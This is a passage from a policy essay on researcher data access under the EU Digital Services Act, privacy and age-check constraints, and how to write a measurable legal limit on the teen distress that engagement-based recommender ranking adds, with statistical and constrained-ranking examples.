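Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers access to platforms' own records. It covers the same very large services that have to assess systemic risks. The European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to that group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers have had the right to ask a platform directly for publicly visible data since 2023, and have been able to apply through a regulator for non-public data, such as ranking logs, since 29 October 2025.

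Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guide, lists seven conditions for the second route. The researcher must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them
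- publish the results free of charge.

She applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform is based. The latter makes the decision and is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If it approves, it gives her "vetted" status for that project and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't hold the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that platforms must supply documentation, including logs of changes to the data, and provide access through a programming interface or a secure environment. A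 change log might have revealed that half of Facebook's American users were missing from the company's dataset. The Irish regulator can also end a project's access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq.

By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) lists illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as common topics. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still not approved any of these requests by mid-September, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful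 Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February. The application failed five of the seven conditions. Although the team members worked full time at two universities, they did not prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also found their security plans and their reasons for needing the data inadequate.

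The applicants generously blame themselves for applying before the guidance was ready. They now see an application as a legal procedure that a whole university has to prepare, including its lawyers and security staff. A demanding procedure is reasonable for records of who watched videos about self-harm. But a researcher who wants to compare TikTok, Instagram and YouTube has to apply separately for each, and small research groups may never try.

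Researchers can use Article 40 to request only data that already exist. If a platform has never asked teenagers about distress, it has no answers to share, and Article 40 does not let researchers order an experiment. Researchers also may not know what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Project Mercury would have been an obvious request for anyone who knew about it, but researchers who didn't know about it could not have requested it.

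The most promising design would combine the two methods. Volunteers answer a questionnaire about their mood and agree to let researchers see their records. The researchers then ask the platform for those volunteers' ranking logs under Article 40. The platform can't object that it lacks the mood data, because the volunteers provide it, and the logs are more complete than a downloaded file.

### A fine over public data

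Enforcement has so far concerned access to public data, the less sensitive route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act, including €40 million for obstructing this access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision, which became public when American politicians released it. X approved no applications in the first five months after the duty took effect, and only 4.7% of applications in May 2024. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications, all part-time. Researchers could buy similar data for at least $5,000 a month.

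The decision also established that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. That should help people who audit feeds with test accounts. In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve, although a board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

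The European Commission made a similar accusation about public data against both companies in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta's binding commitments of 30 November 2026 deal with the other parts of the Commission's case against it, on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation. According to Bruns's notes on Snurblog, researchers' own reports suggest that X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters. Even so, a platform could approve every request for public posts without helping anyone test a harm rule, because public posts don't show who saw them or for how long.

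### What privacy law allows

A score on a depression questionnaire is health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR prohibits companies and researchers from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with suitable safeguards. The prohibition can also cover data from which someone's health can only be inferred. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the details people enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription, because they allow conclusions about someone's health. If a platform labelled a user "probably depressed" based on her late-night viewing, that label would probably be health data too.

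The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of European privacy regulators, state that platforms may not use health data to target adverts through profiling, even with the user's consent. That ban does not cover the feed, but the board thinks that showing someone particular content could count as the kind of automated decision that the GDPR restricts if the consequences for her are serious.

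Under the guidance, a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user when she chooses a feed that isn't based on profiling. Privacy regulators have good reason to want this, but it could hinder a harm test. A permanent comparison group would use such a feed, and a platform could cite the guidance as a reason for having no records of that group. Measuring a group's average distress is a different purpose from profiling its members, and a law that requires the test should state this explicitly.

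### The cost of knowing who is a child

A rule about teenagers also requires someone to know which users are teenagers. The EDPB advises platforms to avoid age checks that let them identify users unambiguously, and not to store a user's age permanently just to comply with the Act's general duty to protect minors. New York, by contrast, makes platforms keep a record of each user's age status for at least five years. A more private check could use an outside service that looks at a document once and issues a digital token that shows only that the person is over 18, provided the service doesn't learn which app they want to open.

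Less intrusive age checks may make more mistakes, which weakens the test. In the earlier example of a platform with 90 million adults and 10 million minors, a check that mistook 2% of adults for minors would put 1.8 million adults in the teenage group. If the ranking raised distress by 0.05 SD among real teenagers and had no effect on adults, the measured increase would be about 0.042 SD. If the margin lay between those two figures, the platform could pass solely because of the misclassified adults. For the test itself, the survey organisation could confirm the ages of a few tens of thousands of respondents and then delete the proof, which is far less intrusive than keeping age records on 100 million people.

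### Keeping distress scores out of the ranking

Measuring users' distress could give a platform a new way to exploit it. With the technique behind Meta's Reels survey model, a platform could use 31,000 distress scores to predict every user's distress. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked document, prepared by Facebook for an advertiser, that said the company could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

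Differential privacy does not remove this risk. It stops the company from learning one respondent's answer, but not from learning the general patterns the research is meant to find. If a study finds that teenagers who replay sad videos after midnight are usually distressed, the company can apply that finding to any teenager who does so, including those who never took the survey.

Predicting distress may add less danger to the feed than it seems, since ranking by watch time can already create rabbit holes without any measure of a user's mood. A platform could also use good predictions to steer people out of rabbit holes. The predictions would be more dangerous in advertising and in the test itself, where the platform could lower the measured rate by not inviting people it expected to be in distress.

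The safest arrangement is to keep individual survey answers from the platform. An auditor would draw the sample at random and give each person a code. An outside organisation would collect the answers on its own website, as NORC did for the deactivation experiments. In an enclave, it would link them to each person's assigned ranking and, with their consent, their viewing log. The platform would supply the logs and receive the group averages, so it could learn whether its new design had made people more distressed without learning which people.

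## Writing a constraint that can be tested

If an auditor and an outside survey organisation can measure distress without exposing anyone, a law can limit distress directly. Most existing and proposed rules instead restrict something easier to inspect. The table sorts these rules by what they restrict.

| What the rule restricts | Test | Data needed | Likely evasion | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
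| Input signals, such as New York's limit on personal data | Compare accounts that follow the same people but behave differently | Test accounts and a list of the system's inputs | Rank by how long everyone else watches | Possibly large: time fell by 10% to 20% when Meta tried partly chronological feeds |
| Objective, such as the Illinois bill's duty to maximise "long-term user value" | Inspect the value model and staff targets | Confidential code, weights and targets | Define value as the chance that a user returns | Unknown; depends on how far the new objective departs from engagement |
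| Interface feature, such as autoplay off by default for minors | Open a new account | None about real users | Keep asking users to turn it back on | Depends on how many do so |
| Exposure, such as a cap on the share of dieting videos | Count labelled videos in real feeds and on test accounts | Viewing logs and labels | Promote similar videos that the labels miss | Varies: Facebook lost visits with a strong demotion but not with a mild one |
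| Outcome, such as a limit on added distress | Survey people randomly assigned to different rankings | Survey answers linked to each person's ranking | Survey too few people, or miss those who quit | The survey, plus any engagement the platform has to give up |
| Procedure, such as a year-long holdout | Check that the experiment and the report exist | Audit records | Choose flattering measures, or report harm and carry on | About 0.02% of revenue in the earlier example of a large platform |

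An inspector can quickly check a rule about inputs or interface features, but a platform can obey such a rule without making anyone less distressed, and obeying it can even make things worse. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. It boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. They think the recommender learned from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos and showed them more. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the increase itself was measured in a randomised experiment. The platform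 would have complied with a law requiring bedtime reminders, but a limit on late-night use would have exposed the problem.

An outcome rule also lets the platform choose its remedy, which is useful because its engineers know the system better than any legislator does. But testing for distress takes months, and some users may be harmed in the meantime. It therefore makes sense for regulators to keep simple rules for features they already have good reason to distrust, and to add an outcome limit for everything else.

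### Why correlation is the wrong test

"Do not optimise for metrics that correlate with distress" sounds like an outcome rule. It names no threshold, so a court might take it to mean any statistically significant correlation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. When the true correlation is zero, the estimate from n users has a standard error of about 1/√n. With a million users, the smallest significant correlation is therefore:

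1.96 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.002

A correlation of 0.002 accounts for 0.0004% of the variation in distress. On a questionnaire with an SD of 5 points, someone one SD above average on the metric would score about 0.01 points higher. Almost everything people do on a platform is related to their age, free time or health at least that strongly, so the rule bans nearly every metric. Read literally, it also covers negative correlations, so it would ban ranking by whether users found a post worth their time if less distressed people say so more often. A platform that surveyed only 500 people would find the rule much easier to meet, because no correlation below 0.088 would be significant.

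Raising the threshold to, say, 0.1 would exclude the trivial cases, but the distress might still be causing the use. If anxious people watch videos because they cannot sleep, a platform that stopped optimising for watch time might not help them.

The rule can also miss real harm. Suppose 500 sociable teenagers use an app heavily and 500 others use it lightly. Without engagement ranking, 5% of the sociable group and 10% of the others would be in distress. Engagement ranking raises the figure for the sociable group to 10% and leaves the others at 10%. Heavy and light users are now equally likely to be in distress, so the correlation between use and distress is zero, although the ranking has caused 25 extra cases.

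In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to audits that look only at what a system recommends. An Instagram feed full of dog videos may mean that the algorithm has trapped the user, or that she ignores everything except dogs. To tell these apart, an auditor has to ask what would happen if something changed. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) say that a causal measure has to specify the change, the outcome, and the calculation that turns the outcome into a number.

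For a limit on engagement optimisation, the change is a switch from one ranking to another, the outcome is each user's distress score, and the calculation is the difference between the two groups' averages. The same method applies to the paired accounts that could test New York's law, where the change is in how an account behaves and the outcome is the feed it receives. That test measures whether the platform uses behaviour to choose the feed, but not whether doing so harms users.

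### The clause in full

The redrafted rule limits the effect of a ranking. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature could change any of them without changing the rule's structure.

*A provider must not use a default ranking that increases distress among young users by the harm margin or more, compared with the reference ranking.*

1. System: the rule covers the default video feed of any social media service with at least one million users aged 13 to 17 in the country. It covers every step that affects the order of the feed, including adjustments after scoring, but not search or private messages.
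2. Population: the test includes users aged 13 to 17, both new and existing. Anyone who leaves the service during the test remains in their assigned group.
3. Measure: distress means the average score on an eight-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire suitable for this age group. The regulator publishes the wording and scoring before the test starts.
4. Comparison: the tester randomly assigns users to the provider's current ranking or to a reference ranking that uses no predicted engagement. Both groups have the same interface and the same safety protections.
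5. Harm margin: the margin is 0.05 SD, using the SD of the reference group. The provider complies if the upper limit of the increase, calculated at the one-sided 95% level, is below the margin. The same margin applies separately to each group of users that the regulator has named in advance.
6. Period: each test lasts 12 months, with surveys at the start, after six months and at the end. The final survey decides the result. A new test starts every year.
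7. Tester: an auditor whom the regulator appoints draws the sample and analyses the results. An independent organisation collects the answers. The provider pays for both but does not see individual answers.
8. Remedy: if the lower limit of the increase is above the margin, the provider must switch young users to the reference ranking within 30 days and may have to pay a fine. If the result is inconclusive, the auditor runs a larger test. If that also fails to show compliance, the provider must change its ranking but pays no fine.

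The eight-question version omits a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. A survey organisation that asked this question would need to be able to identify and help anyone who gave a worrying answer, so the shorter version suits a test that keeps answers separate from names. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the margin is a quarter of a point, which is how much the average rises if one teenager in four reports one symptom as one step more frequent.

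With 9,000 respondents per group, a harmless ranking would pass about 19 times in 20. The remedy would then work like this:

| Measured increase, SD | Lower limit | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.005 | 0.045 | Complies |
| 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.065 | Inconclusive |
| 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.105 | Breach |

Paying 18,000 people $20 for each of three surveys would cost about $1.1 million. The auditor could reduce effects between friends by giving everyone in a town the same ranking, but with 50 respondents per town, this would increase the sample and the cost by about half.

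The regulator needs to choose the reference ranking as carefully as the questionnaire. A chronological feed of followed accounts would be almost empty for a teenager who follows nobody, so she might score badly out of boredom or leave for another app. The regulator could instead specify recent videos on topics that users have picked from a list. The test measures only the difference between the two rankings, so it misses any harm they share. If the reference ranking raised distress by 0.04 SD compared with not using the app, and the provider's ranking raised it by 0.08 SD, the measured increase would be only 0.04 SD. The clause therefore limits the harm from engagement ranking, but a service that complies with it could still be harmful.

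Companies already use rules with this structure. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to launch a change. At least one target metric has to improve significantly. Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, has to stay within a set margin, and no metric may get significantly worse, even by less than its margin. The last condition suits a company that wants to catch every regression, but in a law it would bring back the incentive to survey few people.

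Spotify's quality checks are worth copying, though. One tests whether the two groups are the expected sizes. If the auditor invited equal numbers of users and got 9,300 answers from one group and 8,700 from the other, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The ranking, or the way the provider passed on the invitations, would have affected who answered.

### Engagement minus a price for harm

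For the platform's engineers, the clause turns ranking into a problem of constrained optimisation:

maximise E(r), subject to H(r) ≤ m

Here r is a ranking, E(r) is the engagement it produces, H(r) is the harm it adds compared with the reference ranking, and m is the harm margin. The company can still pursue as much engagement as it likes within the limit. A standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty and rank each post by:

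score = engagement − λ × harm

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily predicted harm counts against a post. Suppose post A scores 0.30 on predicted engagement and 0.08 on predicted harm, while post B scores 0.25 and 0.02.

| λ | Score of post A | Score of post B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.250 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.240 | A |
| 0.83 | 0.233 | 0.233 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.230 | B |

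The order of A and B flips where 0.30 − 0.08λ equals 0.25 − 0.02λ, which gives λ = 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83. Replacing A with B loses 0.05 units of engagement and avoids 0.06 units of harm, or about 0.83 units of engagement lost per unit of harm avoided. λ is therefore the most engagement the platform will give up to avoid one more unit of harm.

How much engagement the platform loses when the margin is tightened depends on where the margin is set. For example, people's feeds might have 1,000 places, each of which can hold a post like A or a post like B. Filling them all with posts like A produces 300 units of engagement and 80 of harm. If the margin is 50, the platform has to replace 500 of those posts with posts like B, and engagement falls to 275. Tightening the margin by one unit would reduce engagement by another 0.83 units. If the margin were 90, the limit would not affect the platform, and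 tightening it by one unit would not reduce engagement.

The two forms are equivalent only under certain conditions. In this example, every place goes to A when λ is below 0.83 and to B when it is above, so the penalty alone never produces the half-and-half mix. With millions of different posts the jumps become small, and a platform can also mix two rankings. A more serious problem is that the formula adds up each post's harm separately. Fifty sad videos in a row may do a great deal of harm even if one does none, so the predicted harm of a video has to depend on what else the person has seen.

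Nobody fills in a depression questionnaire after every post either. The platform would have to predict harm from something more frequent, such as answers about regret, and then check the total effect with the real questionnaire. If the measured harm H is above the margin, it raises λ, and if H is below, it can lower λ:

new λ = old λ + step × (H − m)

With λ at 0.5, a step of 10, measured harm of 0.07 SD and a margin of 0.05 SD, the new λ would be 0.7. The platform would want to aim somewhat below the margin, because the upper limit of the harm estimate has to be below it for the platform to pass. If harm stayed high however far λ rose, the platform would be predicting the wrong thing.

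X's formula already contains such penalties, including a weight of −43.2 on the prediction that a user will press "not interested". But the company sets these penalties itself, and has no limit on measured harm against which to judge whether they are too small. Setting λ by law would not help, because its effect depends on the scale of the platform's other weights. The law should set m and let the platform choose λ.

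### Recommenders built to respect a limit

Engineers have tested constrained ranking on live users, though for commercial purposes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a system that maximises watch time while keeping its choices close to those that do well on secondary goals such as shares. A later version, *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), uses shares, downloads and comments as its secondary goals. All of these are forms of engagement, but the same method could protect users from harm. The 2022 system used a fixed λ because its designers found it hard in practice to say what the limit should be. They accepted whatever result that λ produced, whereas a harm margin requires setting the limit first and adjusting λ to meet it.

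A different method guarantees the limit itself. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, limit the average share of recommended videos that users will flag as unwanted. Their system drops every video whose predicted score falls below a cut-off. To find the cut-off, it uses past data from n users and raises the bar until:

n/(n + 1) × measured share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

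The extra term allows for the finite sample. With 999 users and a limit of 5%, the measured share can be at most about 4.9%. The guarantee holds for any ranking model, as long as future users resemble past ones and a higher cut-off never increases the unwanted share.

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on records from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Removing videos kept the share of unwanted videos within the limit but left short lists and sharply reduced ranking quality. Quality fell less when the system filled the gaps with videos the user had already seen and not flagged, but this broke the guarantee because people sometimes flagged a video only on the second viewing. The guarantee held again once the system reused only videos the person had watched for some time.

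This limit would be weak as a law because it relies on users flagging videos. Only about 29% of the Kuaishou users in the data ever gave negative feedback, and over 95% of those flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. If dieting videos harm a teenager who never presses the button, those videos aren't counted as unwanted. A platform could also meet the limit by making the button harder to find. Flags are a convenient signal for daily ranking, but a legal measure would need a survey to back them up.

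Another approach changes the price from person to person. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a formula called RankAid for people at risk of suicide:

score = relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort

The number v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 for someone stable to 1 for someone in an extreme crisis, and α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. The penalty for harm is α × v, which is zero for most people. In a simulation with film ratings, harmful titles made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations under the ordinary ranking. With α and β at 0.2, none remained once vulnerability reached 0.56. At maximum vulnerability, a standard score for ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a drop of about a third, which the researchers consider acceptable.

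The researchers used a language model to label harmful films, then used those labels both to rank the films and to count the harmful ones. The fall to zero therefore shows that the formula removes films labelled harmful, not that anyone would feel better. Real use would also require an estimate of every user's mental state, which is the sensitive prediction that a survey run by an outside organisation is meant to keep away from the platform.

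A harm penalty can also have no effect. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) study a recommender that never shows harmful items but whose users may find some elsewhere. The recommender maximises the chance of a click minus λ times the chance that the user picks something harmful. The researchers prove that if users' tastes never change, the best policy is to show the most clickable items whatever the value of λ, because a user who clicks on a recommendation is not looking elsewhere.

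The best recommendation policy changes if people's tastes drift towards what they watch. Chee and colleagues simulated this with real film ratings and counted a film as harmful if parents' guides rated any aspect of it "severe". For action films, the rate of harmful choices was 7.1% under a policy that assumed fixed tastes and 5.5% under one that allowed for drift. Clicks were also higher under the second policy, at 81.0% compared with 77.8%, so the two goals did not conflict in this simulation. An auditor who found a harm penalty in a platform's code could not conclude that it reduced harm, which is another reason to test the effect.

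Simulations of how users' preferences change are more useful before a launch. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes using past data to predict how a new ranking would change what people want, and keeping that change within a range the ranking's designers consider safe. A platform could screen out the worst designs this way before any teenager takes part in an experiment.

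Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a two-part recommender designed to reduce compulsive use. One part earns points when a simulated user accepts a recommendation, and the other loses points when the user stays too long. In the simpler version, compulsive behaviour fell but many users eventually left altogether. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use, and engagement was no lower than with a system built only to maximise it. Because the users were mathematical models, the result is at most a reason to try the design on people. The departures in the simpler version are another reason for a test to follow users who leave.

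### Who sets the margin

These designs differ in who sets the limit. The short-video engineers chose the trade-off themselves. De Toni and colleagues would let users set their own limit on unwanted videos, and RankAid would let clinicians adjust its strength. Users should decide how many football clips they see, but a teenager with an eating disorder may set no limit on dieting videos. Clinicians can explain what a given rise in distress means for patients, but they have no special authority to decide how much distress a country should accept for a more entertaining feed.

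That is a decision for a legislature, or for a regulator working within a range that the legislature has set. It would be easier with a measured curve of what each reduction costs. The auditor could assign small groups to several values of λ and publish the results. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| λ | Engagement lost | Increase in distress, SD | Engagement lost per 0.01 SD avoided since the previous row |
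|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.09 | – |
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 3% | 0.04 | 1 point |
| 4 | 9% | 0.03 | 6 points |

The first reductions in harm lose little engagement because the platform starts with posts that are harmful and only slightly more engaging than the alternatives. The last step loses six percentage points of engagement. On a service with 10 million teenagers, a tenth of them above a clinical cut-off, that step would keep about 17,500 teenagers below the cut-off if scores follow a bell curve. Legislators will disagree about whether that is worth the lost engagement, but they will be working from the same numbers. The auditor should produce the curve of harm against engagement, since a company that wanted a wide margin would benefit from overstating how much engagement the first reductions lose.

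In one experiment, leaving Facebook for five extra weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, so a margin of 0.06 SD would let a ranking alone worsen it by about as much as leaving the whole service improved it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers call their reduction of about 0.03 SD in polarisation small but still important, partly because it compares well with earlier experiments. Polarisation and distress are different outcomes, but it would be hard to accept that argument and still dismiss a 0.03 SD rise in distress as trivial.

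A margin can also be too strict to test. At 0.005 SD, a test would need about 495,000 respondents per group to give a harmless ranking an 80% chance of passing, and bias from who chooses to answer could easily exceed the margin. A legislature that wants to tolerate no measurable harm would do better to start at 0.05 SD and publish a schedule for tightening the margin as the surveys improve.

### Groups that an average hides

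Suppose a new ranking raises distress by 0.30 SD among a tenth of teenagers and lowers it by 0.01 SD among the rest. The average increase is 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.021 SD. With enough respondents, the platform would pass a test with a margin of 0.05 SD, even though the increase among the harmed tenth is six times that margin.

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to measure and publish the total harm their recommenders do to at-risk populations. Publication would reveal this harm, but only a separate limit for each group would forbid it. The regulator has to name the groups before the test, because a platform that chose them afterwards could divide its users in a way that hid the harm. Membership also has to depend on facts from before the test. If "heavy users" meant people who used the app heavily during the test, a ranking that increased compulsive use would change who belonged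 to the group.

A harmless ranking is more likely to fail by chance when it has to meet several separate limits. If it has to pass ten independent checks and has an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues show that increasing the statistical power of each check solves this. Dividing a 20% overall risk of failure by ten allows 2% for each check, so a harmless ranking needs a 98% chance of passing each one. The significance level needs no correction, because a harmful ranking can pass overall only if it passes, by chance, the check it should fail.

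At a margin of 0.05 SD, each of the ten groups would then need about 11,000 respondents per ranking, or 110,000 per ranking in total if the groups did not overlap. Widening the margin to 0.10 SD for small groups would reduce this to about 2,700 per group, but the law would then allow more harm to some teenagers because they are harder to study. Naming fewer groups would be fairer. With four groups, such as girls, under-16s, the heaviest tenth of users and people already in distress, each would need about 8,700 respondents per ranking. If all four had to be surveyed separately, the test would cost about $4.2 million instead of $1.1 million.

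Limits set for named groups protect only the people in those groups, so a rule can also limit harm among the worst-affected users, whoever they are. Financial analysts use a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender by Singh and colleagues that uses this measure to limit users' cumulative exposure to health risks. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) reports the usual trade-off in a test on advert recommendations, where the constrained systems got fewer clicks on average but did better in the worst cases. For distress, the auditor could compare the average distress score of the most distressed 5% of users under each ranking.

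A simpler limit applies to the share of teenagers above a clinical cut-off. A test to rule out a rise from 10% to 11% would need about 11,000 respondents per group to give a harmless ranking an 80% chance of passing. Neither limit identifies the individuals whom the ranking harmed, because nobody uses both feeds at once. If 11% of one group and 10% of the other are above the cut-off, the ranking pushed at least 1% of users over it. It may have pushed 3% over and brought another 2% below, but a survey of the two groups could not distinguish these cases.
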